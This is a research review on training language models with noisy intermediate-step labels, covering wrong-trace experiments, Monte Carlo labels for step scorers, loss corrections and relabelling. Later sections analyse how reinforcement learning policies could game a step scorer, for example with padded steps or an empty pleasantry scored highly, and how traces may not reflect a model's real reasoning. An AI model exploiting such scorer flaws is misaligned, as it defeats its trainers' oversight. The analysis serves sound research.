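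Noisy auxiliary labels can hurt performance in other settings. *Unprejudiced Training Auxiliary Tasks Makes Primary Better* (2024) reports tests on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, with two extra tasks whose labels were noisy. Performance dropped clearly when all tasks had equal weight. Setting the weights from each task's uncertainty and gradient size recovered a benefit without reducing the noisy tasks' weights to zero. Both studies found that noisy labels can still be useful at the right weight, but they found different amounts of harm from the wrong weight. Neither study varied how systematic the errors were.

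### Step labels for hidden reasoning

Step labels on hidden layers are now used mainly for *latent reasoning*, in which a language model carries out its intermediate steps as hidden vectors instead of text. This saves time because the model writes far fewer tokens. *Coconut*, an early method, supervised these hidden steps only through the final answer. According to *SIM-CoT*, its accuracy with the small language model GPT-2 generally improved as the number of hidden steps rose from one to four, then collapsed to 12.5% at five. The hidden vectors had become nearly identical, and although they still encoded numbers, they had lost most information about operators such as plus and minus.

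*SIM-CoT*'s step decoder raised Coconut's accuracy with GPT-2 on grade-school mathematics from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above the 42.7% of a model trained to write out its steps. The gain was smaller for CODI, which already trains hidden reasoning to match written reasoning. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, CODI's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.1%, still below the 71.7% for written steps.

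The step labels came from 385,000 problems that researchers had generated with GPT-4, with each solution reduced to expressions such as 12 × 3 = 36. Any mistakes GPT-4 made in those expressions became training targets. No one seems to have run tests that corrupt such labels at known rates, so the effect of errors on latent reasoning mostly has to be inferred from the gradient.

The structure suggests that wrong labels could make the decoded steps wrong without affecting the answer. As with written steps, the answer can draw directly on the question. Each hidden vector contains hundreds of numbers, and the decoder may use only some of them. If the decoder produces "12 × 8 = 96" from a vector, the vector contains enough information for that text, but the answer may depend on something else in it.

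*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes an alternative for models that run the same layers several times. The output layer that writes the answer also predicts the steps, so step labels train it directly. The paper contrasts this with a separate decoder like the one in *SIM-CoT*, whose supervision doesn't pass through the answer's output layer. Sharing the output layer ties the steps more closely to the answer, which is desirable if the labels are right but also lets wrong labels affect the answer more directly.

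### When the wrong step is text to imitate

The most common way to train on intermediate steps is to have a language model imitate written solutions. The loss is cross-entropy, summed over every token of the working (called the *trace*) and the answer. If the trace has 98 tokens and the answer has two, the trace contributes 98 of the 100 terms. Including a step in the training text has the same effect as labelling it correct, even if the step is wrong.

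*Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (Havrilla and Iyer, 2024) compares errors that stay in one place with errors that spread. Havrilla and Iyer trained a 410-million-parameter model on 20,000 arithmetic problems with traces produced by a program. *Static* noise alters a trace after the program has finished. In the pen problem, it could produce "12 × 8 = 86" followed by "96 − 20 = 76". *Dynamic* noise alters a value during the computation, so later steps use the wrong value. It could produce "12 × 8 = 86" followed by "86 − 20 = 66".

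With static noise, the model learned addition perfectly even when 70% of the digits in every training example were wrong, and failed only at 90%. The distribution of the errors may explain both results. If a changed digit is equally likely to become any of the other nine, then at 70% noise the right digit still appears 30% of the time and each wrong digit only about 8%, so a model that picks the most likely digit will be right. At 90% noise, every digit appears 10% of the time, so the right one is no more likely than the others. The model tolerated less noise when finding the median of a list, because that task involved harder steps such as division by two.

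Dynamic noise did more damage at lower levels. Havrilla and Iyer attribute this to its effect on every later step, which leaves the model no reliable earlier values to check against. But dynamic noise also makes the final answer wrong, as the pen example shows, so part of the damage may come from wrong answer labels rather than wrong steps.

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that a newer model with 4 billion parameters was similarly tolerant of local errors. Corrupting 5%, 10% or 20% of the training steps caused no significant loss of accuracy.

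### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) went much further and used traces unrelated to the problem. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a 30 × 30 maze. Each training example contained the maze, a trace of the search algorithm A\* and a correct path. The trace lists the cells that A\* explores and its estimates of their distance from the start and the goal, so a program can check every step.

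In the *swapped* version, each maze kept its correct path but had another maze's trace. The researchers trained on 500,000 examples of either loop-free mazes or mazes with randomly placed walls, then tested on several kinds of maze. The table shows the share of mazes solved.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | Loop-free | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
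| Loop-free | Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Loop-free | Cave-like | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Random walls | not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Loop-free | not reported | 40.8% | 45.8% |
| Random walls | Cave-like | not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace, yet they solved about as many mazes as the others. On unfamiliar mazes, they often solved many more. Their advantage on random-wall mazes remained when the researchers changed the starting weights or reshuffled the traces.

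The swapped traces must have helped somehow, because training without traces gave only 10.0%. Their content can't have indicated which way to go, but the model may have learned general facts about mazes from them, or used the extra tokens to compute the path internally. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that the traces' consistency matters, not their meaning.

Training on correct traces may also hurt a model by teaching it to take its path from its own trace, since it will then fail if the trace goes wrong. Among the models trained on random-wall mazes, 31% of the correct-trace model's traces were too garbled for the checker to parse, compared with 4% of the swapped-trace model's. Some of the swapped-trace model's lead may therefore come from ignoring a trace that it couldn't use anyway.

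Partial swapping is closer to real label error, and it gave lower accuracy than leaving all traces correct or swapping all of them. With 50,000 training examples, accuracy on loop-free mazes was 64.7% when a quarter of the traces were swapped, 61.8% at a half and 60.0% at three quarters. A model can learn to use reliable traces or to disregard useless ones, but either strategy hurts accuracy when the two are mixed.

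Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct paths, didn't reliably repair the traces. The model trained on correct random-wall traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on random-wall mazes, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The corresponding model for loop-free mazes still produced almost entirely valid traces.

A test with a larger pretrained model suggests the opposite of the main result. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 loop-free mazes. The model did worse when trained with swapped traces than with correct ones on all five kinds of test maze, and worse than with no traces on four of them. On long-corridor mazes, it solved 99.3% with correct traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 78.2% with none. Correct steps helped this model on some unfamiliar mazes, while irrelevant steps added essentially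 nothing. The researchers nevertheless describe the outcome as largely consistent with their other findings.

### Wrong traces in question answering

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested wrong traces on questions about short texts. Each trace had two steps, naming the type of question and then quoting the relevant fact. In the incorrect version, both steps were wrong but the final answer was right. The researchers fine-tuned small pretrained models on three datasets. CoTemp has questions about which events happened at the same time, MARCO contains real search queries, and bAbI tests simple deductions.

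| Dataset | Model | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

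Incorrect traces did better on CoTemp with the two smaller models, by 11 and 6 points. Correct traces did better on MARCO with both models and on bAbI with Llama. On bAbI with Qwen, incorrect traces led by three of the 376 test questions. With the larger Llama model, correct traces did better on CoTemp by 2.7 points, but on 950 questions that gap could be chance. Bhambri and colleagues present the larger-model test as confirming their conclusions, but it confirms only that a model can answer well after training on incorrect traces, not that incorrect traces are better.

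The column for no traces helps explain the CoTemp results. Training on incorrect traces gave results close to training on answers alone, as one would expect if the models ignored the traces. Training on correct traces lowered accuracy in the smaller models. After this training, they named the right question type only 47% and 39% of the time, so relying on their own traces could easily mislead them. As with the mazes, correct traces may lower accuracy because the model uses them before it can produce them well.

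The incorrect traces may also have been more useful than intended. On MARCO, models trained on them quoted the relevant fact more often than models trained on correct traces (52.5% versus 40.6% of cases for Qwen). A model that had only learned to copy wrong facts wouldn't do this. Either the wrong facts overlapped with the right ones or the scoring was lenient, and both would make wrong traces look less harmful than they are.

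The study also asked 100 people to rate different kinds of trace. They found the short, verified traces easiest to follow and the long traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 hardest. But training on the R1 traces gave three of the four models their most accurate answers on CoTemp. Choosing training traces by answer accuracy alone can therefore favour reasoning that people find hard to follow.

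### Problems too long to solve without the steps

Grade-school mathematics is a clearer case where the content of the steps matters. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters on iGSM, which generates word problems and records exactly which quantities each step should use. Training problems had up to 15 operations and test problems up to 23. The table shows the share of correct answers.

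| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Swapped traces lowered accuracy to 81.7%, from 87.6% with no traces. These averages understate the loss on long problems because most problems in that column are short. The swapped model solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 37% of those with ten, compared with 58% for the model without traces. On the longest problems, the swapped model did little better than always answering zero, which would be right about 15% of the time.

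Puduppully and colleagues suggest why mazes and word problems differ. Unfamiliar mazes have a different layout but the same size, while longer word problems need a longer chain of calculations, each depending on the last. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how long a chain it can compute without writing anything down. Beyond that limit, the written steps have to contain real intermediate results.

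The scrambled traces fit this explanation. Scrambling put the tokens of the opening sentences in random order, so none of the resulting traces passed the checker, but they could still contain steps needed for the answer. Scrambling the first tenth made no difference, probably because opening sentences mostly record simple values that the model can compute internally. Scrambling the first 30% hurt performance on long problems, but the model still did far better than one trained without traces.

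Even training on correct traces didn't guarantee valid reasoning. When the model trained on them gave a right answer, its trace was invalid 0.5% of the time at 15 operations and 31.6% of the time at 23. This is partly because iGSM's arithmetic uses only the numbers 0 to 22, so wrong steps lead to right answers more often than they would in ordinary arithmetic. Of the 750 right answers with invalid traces at 23 operations, 234 came from using a wrong quantity or combination that happened to have the right value, and 119 from a wrong value that the model later multiplied by zero.

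The counts are also evidence that the trace mattered. At 23 operations, the model's answer was right 94% of the time when its trace was valid and 32% of the time when it was not. This doesn't prove that one caused the other, since some problems may be hard enough to spoil both trace and answer. But the swapped models show no such link between the two.

### What an unharmed answer means

A model trained on examples with wrong steps can still answer correctly for two reasons. It may have learned the right steps despite the noise, as in the addition experiment, where the correct digits were still the most common. Or it may have stopped using the steps, as the swapped models did. Answer accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, but the supervision has improved the reasoning only in the first.

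Consistent mistakes in the training steps tend to make a model's answers wrong if the answers depend on the steps. If the answers don't get worse, the steps probably have little influence on them, and someone who reads the steps learns little about how the model reached its answer. Both outcomes are a problem for anyone who supervises steps to make a model's reasoning trustworthy. Only random, local errors avoid this problem, because enough data can average them out.

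Comparing a model trained on traces with one trained on answers alone partly tests whether the model uses the traces to reach its answers. If the traces bring no improvement, as with the swapped ones in iGSM, the model probably doesn't use them. An improvement doesn't prove that it does, since the swapped maze traces brought a large one. A more direct test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

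During imitation, these models reproduced the faults in their training text, including faults of style. They weren't learning to exploit the labeller's errors, because no score rewarded them for steps that looked better than they were. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model on traces that calculated every quantity in a problem, needed or not. It added about 2.5 unnecessary calculations per trace on 15-operation problems, while the model trained on minimal traces added almost none.

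The results could still make it easier to game a step scorer later. At 23 operations, just over half of the invalid traces with right final answers passed every syntax and arithmetic check and failed only because they used the wrong quantities. A step scorer that learned to check only the arithmetic would accept these traces.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to large models. The clearest results come from models with 124 to 410 million parameters on tasks where a program can check each step, and the pretrained models had at most 8 billion parameters. Swapping whole traces is also an extreme kind of error. Real labellers produce mostly sensible steps with some plausible mistakes, so their labels are more like the partly swapped mazes, where accuracy fell.

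A model's size probably affects which problems it needs written steps for. Without written steps, the small model trained from scratch solved 10.0% of loop-free mazes and the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B solved 99.7%, although Qwen3-8B's original training may have included similar puzzles. A larger model can compute more of the solution internally, so it may be able to ignore wrong steps on problems where a small model would have to rely on them.

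## Training a step scorer on noisy labels

A step scorer is trained only to predict the step labels, so it can't ignore bad steps and still learn from the answers, as a model trained on both steps and answers can.

### What a scorer learns from Monte Carlo labels

Engineers usually build a scorer from a language model. Xie and colleagues insert a marker after each step and train the model to predict one of two special tokens there, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect". The probability of the first token is the step's score, r. With y as the step label, the loss for each step is the cross-entropy

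−y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r)

and the loss for a solution is the sum over its steps. Zhang and colleagues delete every step after the first one labelled "incorrect". If that step is number j, the loss for the remaining steps is

−log(r₁ × r₂ × … × r_{j−1} × (1 − r_j))

which is low when the scorer gives a high probability to the first error being at step j. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes predicting this position as the usual training objective.

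Cross-entropy is lowest when the score equals the average label across steps the scorer cannot distinguish. With soft Monte Carlo labels, that average is the chance that a continuation succeeds. With hard labels, it is the chance that at least one of the sampled continuations succeeds. The scorer therefore learns to rate an easily corrected mistake above a correct first step in an Olympiad problem. Zhang and colleagues call a model that predicts future success a *value model*, and argue that training a step scorer on Monte Carlo labels produces one.

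They tested this by training 7-billion-parameter scorers on different labels. The table gives results on ProcessBench, where F1 is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of faulty solutions in which the scorer finds the first error, and the share of error-free solutions it accepts. The last two columns give these accuracies for Olympiad problems.

| Source of labels | Solutions | Average F1 | Olympiad errors located | Faultless Olympiad solutions passed |
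|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% |
| Monte Carlo and judge agree | 1,500,000 | 73.5 | 55.7% | 85.5% |

The difference is clearest on solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, since a value model is unlikely to give them low scores. ProcessBench contains 161 such solutions to Olympiad problems. A scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels located the error in 4.3% of them, compared with 31.7% for the scorer trained on human labels and 48.4% for the scorer in the last row.

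### Correcting the loss for known error rates

If engineers know a labeller's error rates, they can build them into the loss. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) gives two ways to do this. Let a be the share of wrong steps that the labeller accepts and b the share of right steps that it rejects.

*Forward correction* converts the score into the probability that the labeller would write "correct",

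(1 − b)r + a(1 − r)

and applies cross-entropy to that number instead of r. Take the earlier labeller with a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, who marks a step "correct" 55% of the time when its true probability of being right is 0.3. An ordinary scorer learns 0.55. With forward correction, the loss is lowest at r = 0.3, because 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.55.

*Backward correction* reweights the losses and leaves the score unchanged. For the same labeller, the loss on a step labelled "correct" becomes 1.2 times the ordinary loss for "correct" minus 0.2 times the loss for "incorrect". For a step labelled "incorrect", it becomes 1.8 times the loss for "incorrect" minus 0.8 times the loss for "correct". Averaged over the labeller's mistakes, these corrected losses equal the loss on clean labels. The weights come from dividing by 1 − a − b, so they grow without limit as the labeller approaches guessing, and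 the updates become erratic. Forward correction did better in Patrini and colleagues' tests on images and text.

An audit can supply the two rates. In the earlier audit example, the labeller accepted 90 of 160 wrong steps and rejected 30 of 840 right ones, so a is 0.56 and b is 0.04. Patrini and colleagues also estimate the rates without an audit, from a trained model's predictions on examples that certainly belong to one class. They found this estimate to be the weak point of the method.

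Both corrections assume that the rates are the same for every step, which isn't true of Monte Carlo labels. Suppose the hard rule accepts 90% of wrong steps and all right ones on easy problems, but 10% of wrong steps and 60% of right ones on hard problems. If both kinds of problem are equally common, the average rates are a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, and forward correction predicts a "correct" label with probability 0.5 + 0.3r, which is at most 0.8. A wrong step in an easy problem gets that label 90% of the time, so its score goes to 1. A right step in a hard problem gets it 60% of the time, so its score settles at 0.33. The wrong step already scored higher without the correction, and the correction widens the gap from 0.3 to 0.67.

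The same formula would recover the truth for both easy and hard problems if each group had its own rates. But the rates also depend on the kind of mistake and on the model that writes the continuations, and each further division needs its own audit. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) calls such rate estimates brittle for language-model reward models in general.

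### Keeping labels on which two methods agree

A judge model reads the step itself, so it supplies information that sampling lacks. Zhang and colleagues' *consensus filtering* compares Monte Carlo labels with those of a judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and keeps a solution only if both put the first error at the same step or both find no error. This kept about 40% of their 860,000 solutions. A scorer trained on that 40% did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

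The quality of the surviving labels depends on whether the two methods make the same mistakes. Suppose Monte Carlo sampling finds the first error in 50% of faulty ten-step solutions and the judge finds it in 60%. If their misses are independent and spread evenly over the other steps, the methods agree on the right step in 30% of solutions and on the same wrong step in about 2%, so 93% of the surviving labels are right. If the misses are still independent but half of each method's fall on the same later step, where the consequences of the error become obvious, the methods agree on a wrong step in nearly 6% of solutions, and only 84% of the surviving labels are right.

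Zhang and colleagues trained their final scorer on 1.5 million solutions, filtered from 3 million. Its F1 of 73.5 reflects both the larger dataset and the filter. A version with 72 billion parameters reached 78.3.

Hard and soft labels gave similar results on the unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering, probably because soft labels mark many correct steps as only partly correct. Requiring more than one successful continuation before labeling a step correct made the scorer worse.

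### Rescaling a label by the model's success rate

Ding and colleagues' method, SCAN, does not use a judge. It samples 64 or 128 solutions to each question and records the share with the right answer, called the *self-confidence* (SC). It keeps questions with high self-confidence, where Monte Carlo labels are more reliable. Solutions with right answers enter the training set with every step labelled "correct". For solutions with wrong answers, SCAN runs eight continuations from each step in turn and takes the first step from which none reaches the right answer as the predicted error.

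Ding and colleagues had found that the predicted error often comes shortly after the real one. SCAN therefore softens the labels on the two steps before it. If c is the share of continuations that succeed from a step, the label is

min(c / SC, 1)

for those two steps and 1 for any earlier step. The predicted error gets 0.

Suppose the model solves a question 80% of the time, and one of its solutions makes a mistake in step 4. Two of the eight continuations from step 4 repair the mistake, and none succeeds from step 5. The hard rule labels step 4 as 1. SCAN divides the step's success rate by the model's success rate on the question, which gives 0.25 / 0.8 = 0.31. If six of eight continuations succeed from step 3, SCAN labels that step 0.75 / 0.8 = 0.94. Steps 1 and 2 get 1. If the scorer currently rates step 4 at 0.9, the hard label pushes the score up with strength 0.1, the gap between the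 label and the score, while SCAN's label pushes it down with strength 0.59.

Dividing by SC keeps a step from getting a low label just because the question is difficult. If the model had solved this question only 25% of the time, two successes in eight would be its normal rate, and step 4 would get a label of 1. But the formula doesn't detect repairs, so the label would also be 1 if seven of the eight continuations had repaired the mistake.

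With 197,000 solutions, SCAN produced a scorer with an average F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench. Ding and colleagues present this as a rise from the 19.9 that the same language model scored when prompted to act as a judge, before any scorer training. Training on almost any step labels would have raised that score. In a fairer comparison, they trained two scorers on 100,000 solutions each and used QwQ-32B as a judge for both. The scorer with ordinary Monte Carlo labels reached 52.5, and the one with SCAN's labels reached 60.8.

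The method also takes little compute. Labels from a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 101,000 solutions gave an F1 of 56.8, about the same as human labels. Producing the full set took 374.5 GPU-hours.

The two scorers have similar averages but make different mistakes. On Olympiad problems, the scorer trained on the full SCAN set located 44.2% of first errors, compared with 35.7% for the scorer trained on human labels. But it passed only 47.8% of faultless solutions, compared with 87.3%, and wrongly flagged errors in the rest. These false alarms are consistent with the known tendency of Monte Carlo labels to turn negative too early on hard problems. Choosing easier training questions didn't remove that tendency.

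SCAN accepts every step of a solution that reaches the right answer, so it can't repair the labels when one of those steps is wrong, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. They also sorted 60 ProcessBench errors by type, and their scorer caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual misunderstandings. These counts are small, but labeling steps by sampling continuations could plausibly cause such a gap if continuations reach the right answer more often after a flawed argument than after a wrong number.

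### Removing repairs, then relabelling

Before counting successes, Xie and colleagues use a 7-billion-parameter model to check directly whether each successful continuation corrected a flaw in the step under test. If it did, they count it as a failure. Suppose three of eight continuations from "12 × 8 = 86" reach the correct answer, 76, all by redoing the multiplication. If the model detects all three corrections, the success count falls to zero and the hard rule marks the step wrong.

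The judge has to catch every repair, because a single missed one leaves the label at "correct". If it catches each with probability 0.8, independently, it catches all of three repairs about half the time and all of six about a quarter of the time. This may be why the labels' accuracy, measured against human labels, rose only from 66.5% to 69.3% with the sampling model that Xie and colleagues used for training. The judge is also asked whether the step is correct, so some of the gain may come from its own assessment of the step, as in consensus filtering.

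The second stage, *noise-aware iterative training*, uses the scorer to revise its own training labels. After a first round of training, the scorer rates every step in the training set. The score replaces the existing label if the two differ by more than a threshold. The scorer is then trained again, and the threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 over three rounds. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, calls the mixing of labels with predictions "label refurbishment". *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) combines label refurbishment with forward correction.

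All three scorers in the next table trained on the same 128,000 solutions, with about a million steps.

| Training labels | Average F1 | Olympiad errors located | Faultless Olympiad solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Monte Carlo | 30.4 | 12.6% | 60.1% |
| Repairs removed | 44.3 | 22.5% | 61.2% |
| Repairs removed, then relabelled | 57.4 | 35.8% | 60.5% |

The gains are large, but their split between the two stages is less certain than the table suggests, because the accuracies Xie and colleagues list for the middle scorer imply an average F1 of about 47. The final scorer's average F1 is still well below the 73.5 reached by Zhang and colleagues, who trained their scorer on nearly twelve times as many solutions, with labels from a much larger judge.

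The last column barely changes. Xie and colleagues designed the relabelling mainly to fix the labels of correct steps that Monte Carlo sampling had marked wrong, yet the scorer still found errors in about 40% of the correct Olympiad solutions. On the even harder Omni-MATH problems, though, the share of correct solutions it accepted rose from 55.7% to 61.9%.

### Whether a scorer can correct its own labels

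Relabelling assumes that when the scorer's prediction differs strongly from a label, the label is usually wrong. Xie and colleagues justify this by saying that few errors remain after the first stage, but about 31% of the labels still differed from people's judgments.

A gradient formula from Li and colleagues helps to show what relabelling does. They model the scorer as a logistic regression on the hidden features φ of a step, and the gradient from one label is

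(r − y) × φ

If the scorer's own prediction r replaces the label y, the gradient is zero, so the label no longer changes the scorer. A new scorer trained on that label would learn to reproduce the old one's prediction. Relabelling therefore adds no outside information about the step. It can help only by using what the scorer learned from other steps or before this training.

If a group of steps look alike to the scorer and are all correct, but 20% are randomly mislabelled "incorrect", the scorer learns to give them all a score of 0.8 in the first round. Relabelling then replaces any label that differs from this score by more than 0.3 with the score itself. The wrong labels therefore rise from 0 to 0.8, while the correct labels stay at 1. This raises the average label from 0.8 to 0.96, which removes most of the error.

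Now suppose 90% of the arithmetic slips that continuations usually repair are labelled "correct", although all of them are wrong. After the first round, the scorer gives these slips 0.9. The mistaken labels differ from that score by only 0.1 and stay, while the accurate labels change from 0 to 0.9. This raises the average label to 0.99 and removes the only evidence that the slips are wrong. In both cases relabelling strengthens the majority label, so it is safe only where most labels on each recognisable kind of step are right, which an overall accuracy of 69% doesn't guarantee.

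When the labels are closer to evenly split, the procedure stalls. If 60% of similar steps are labeled "correct", the scorer learns to predict 0.6 for them. Both kinds of label differ from 0.6 by more than 0.3, so every label becomes 0.6.

These examples assume a scorer that fits the average label exactly. A real scorer starts from a language model that already has some mathematical ability, so it may not follow a false pattern that it hasn't fully learned. The rise from 44.3 to 57.4 on ProcessBench supports this. People labelled that benchmark, so the rise can't merely reflect a scorer's agreement with its own outputs.

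A weaker scorer should have less knowledge with which to resist wrong labels. When Xie and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, relabelling raised the average F1 by 6.6 points instead of 13.1. On Olympiad problems it lowered F1 from 22.8 to 21.4. The small scorer located slightly fewer errors than before (16.5%, down from 17.1%) and passed fewer faultless solutions (54.8%, down from 57.6%). These changes are small but consistent with a scorer entrenching its mistakes on problems beyond its ability. Xie and colleagues checked the filtered labels against human ones but don't report checking the relabelled ones, although that would test the risk directly.

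### Leaving doubtful labels out

When nobody can tell whether a label is wrong, discarding it may be safer than changing it. Li and colleagues' analysis shows how much noise a bad label adds. If random flips occur at rate η, and q now stands for the true probability that a step is correct, the average squared size of the gradient at the ideal scorer is proportional to

(1 − 4η)q(1 − q) + η

Suppose a calibrated scorer trained with cross-entropy gives a step probability q of being correct. Without label flips, the expected squared gradient on its logit is q(1 − q). For a step with q = 0.99, randomly flipping 20% of labels raises this from 0.01 to 0.20, so nearly all of the squared gradient comes from the flips. For a step with q = 0.5, it stays at 0.25. Random errors therefore do the most harm on clear-cut steps. This calculation assumes random flips and doesn't cover systematic errors.

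Li and colleagues found that their scorer got worse when they labeled steps incorrect if only one or two of 16 continuations succeeded. F1 on a test of reasoning about images fell from 65.1 to 63.0, presumably because some of these steps are correct but belong to hard problems. Using soft labels on every step gave an F1 of 61.5.

They instead ranked whole solutions by

(p(1 − p) + 0.05) × R

where p is the share of steps labelled "correct" and R is the average success rate of those steps. Suppose three of a solution's five steps carry that label, with an average success rate of 0.8. The solution gets (0.24 + 0.05) × 0.8 = 0.23. With an average success rate of only 1/16 it would get 0.02, and a solution with no labelled errors and a success rate of 0.9 would get 0.045. Training on the top tenth gave an F1 of 65.5, slightly above the 65.1 from all 565,000 solutions, while a random tenth gave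 62.9. A second base model needed a quarter of the data to match its full-data result.

Ranking by R alone did worse than choosing a quarter of the solutions at random, because it tends to select solutions with few labelled errors. R also can't identify mistakes that continuations nearly always repair, because those steps have a high success rate. The selection removes unreliable labels more effectively than consistently wrong ones.

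Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, discard the Monte Carlo labels altogether and train on final answers. Their scorer estimates, after each step, the probability that the solution so far contains an error. A weighted average of these estimates has to predict whether the final answer is wrong, with more weight on higher estimates:

weight of step t ∝ exp(p_t / α)

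Here p_t is the estimate after step t, and α controls how sharply the weights favour the highest estimate. With α = 0.2, estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 average to 0.87, so a wrong answer mainly trains the scorer to raise the third estimate. When the researchers used only the highest estimate, the scorer soon made useful predictions only at the last step, because the complete solution is enough to judge the answer.

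This avoids errors from sampled continuations, but it assumes that an answer is wrong if and only if at least one step is wrong. A right answer with a faulty step therefore trains the scorer to score that step as correct, as also happens in SCAN.

### What label noise costs when a scorer picks answers

Xie and colleagues also used their scorers for best-of-N with eight solutions per problem. Qwen models of different sizes wrote the solutions, and the table shows their average share of correct answers on four mathematics tests. A *greedy* answer is the one a model gives when it always chooses the most likely next token.

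| Model writing the solutions | Greedy answer | Majority vote | Scorer, raw labels | Scorer, repairs removed | Scorer, also relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 66.3% | 60.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% |
| 7 billion | 68.8% | 72.1% | 70.1% | 71.2% | 73.0% |
| 14 billion | 72.7% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 75.9% |
| 32 billion | 77.9% | 75.1% | 69.7% | 75.1% | 76.5% |

Generating eight solutions and choosing one with the raw-label scorer was worse than taking a single greedy answer with the 14-billion-parameter model, and 8.2 points worse with the 32-billion-parameter model. The repairs recovered most of the loss, but the final scorer still did worse than the greedy answer at 32 billion parameters. Compared with majority voting, which needs no scorer, it was only 0.1 points better at 14 billion parameters and was worse at 3 billion.

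The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the raw labels, because Xie and colleagues rated each solution by the average of its step scores. Zhang and colleagues found that scorers trained on Monte Carlo labels choose solutions better when only the last step's score is used, since that score already estimates whether the whole solution succeeds. For scorers trained on human or judge labels, multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest worked better.

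SCAN's larger scorer reached 70.1% correct answers on solutions from a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 68.7% for majority voting and 69.3% for the scorer trained on human labels.

Best-of-N can also hide the damage from wrong labels. When Zhang and colleagues compared label sources, the Monte Carlo scorer chose the most right answers (65.9%), followed by the judge-trained scorer (65.3%) and the one trained on human labels (64.9%), but none beat majority voting (66.2%). On ProcessBench, the order of the three scorers was reversed. Best-of-N counts only final answers, so it favours a scorer that predicts eventual success and penalises one that rejects a right answer for its faulty reasoning. Someone choosing among the three by best-of-N would pick the Monte Carlo scorer, even though it located the first error in only one in eight faulty Olympiad solutions.

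## Rewarding a model with an unreliable step scorer

Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning updates the model in every round. Over hundreds of rounds, solutions that exploit a rare flaw in the scorer can come to dominate the model's output.

### From step scores to rewards

As with answer labels, training compares the rewards of several responses to the same problem and gives each response a positive or negative weight. A step scorer produces several scores per response, so the training algorithm must first combine them into one reward.

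The usual way to combine the scores is to add them. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called PURE, which uses the lowest score instead. Suppose a scorer gives good steps positive scores and bad steps negative ones, and the policy writes three responses to a problem. Each training weight in the table is the response's reward minus the average reward of the other two.

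| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum | Weight from sums | Weight from minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three padding steps, then an error | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, −0.8 | 1.9 | −0.8 | +0.63 | −1.68 |
| Two sound steps | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | +0.18 | +0.73 |
| One empty pleasantry | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.80 | +0.95 |

Summing the step scores ranks the padded solution with the error first, and taking their minimum ranks the pleasantry first. Neither method ranks the sound solution first, although no single score is absurd. The padding and the pleasantry contain no mistakes, and the scorer did detect the error.

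An extra step can lower the minimum step score but never raise it, so rewarding the minimum favours short responses. This may do little harm at first, because most of the penalty falls on responses with errors. But if the policy stops writing the padded error, only the sound solution and the pleasantry remain, with weights of −0.15 and +0.15. A run could therefore improve for some time before the pleasantry becomes the most common response.

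The two rules also treat the steps within a response differently. With sums, each step gets credit for its own score and all later ones:

credit for step t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_n

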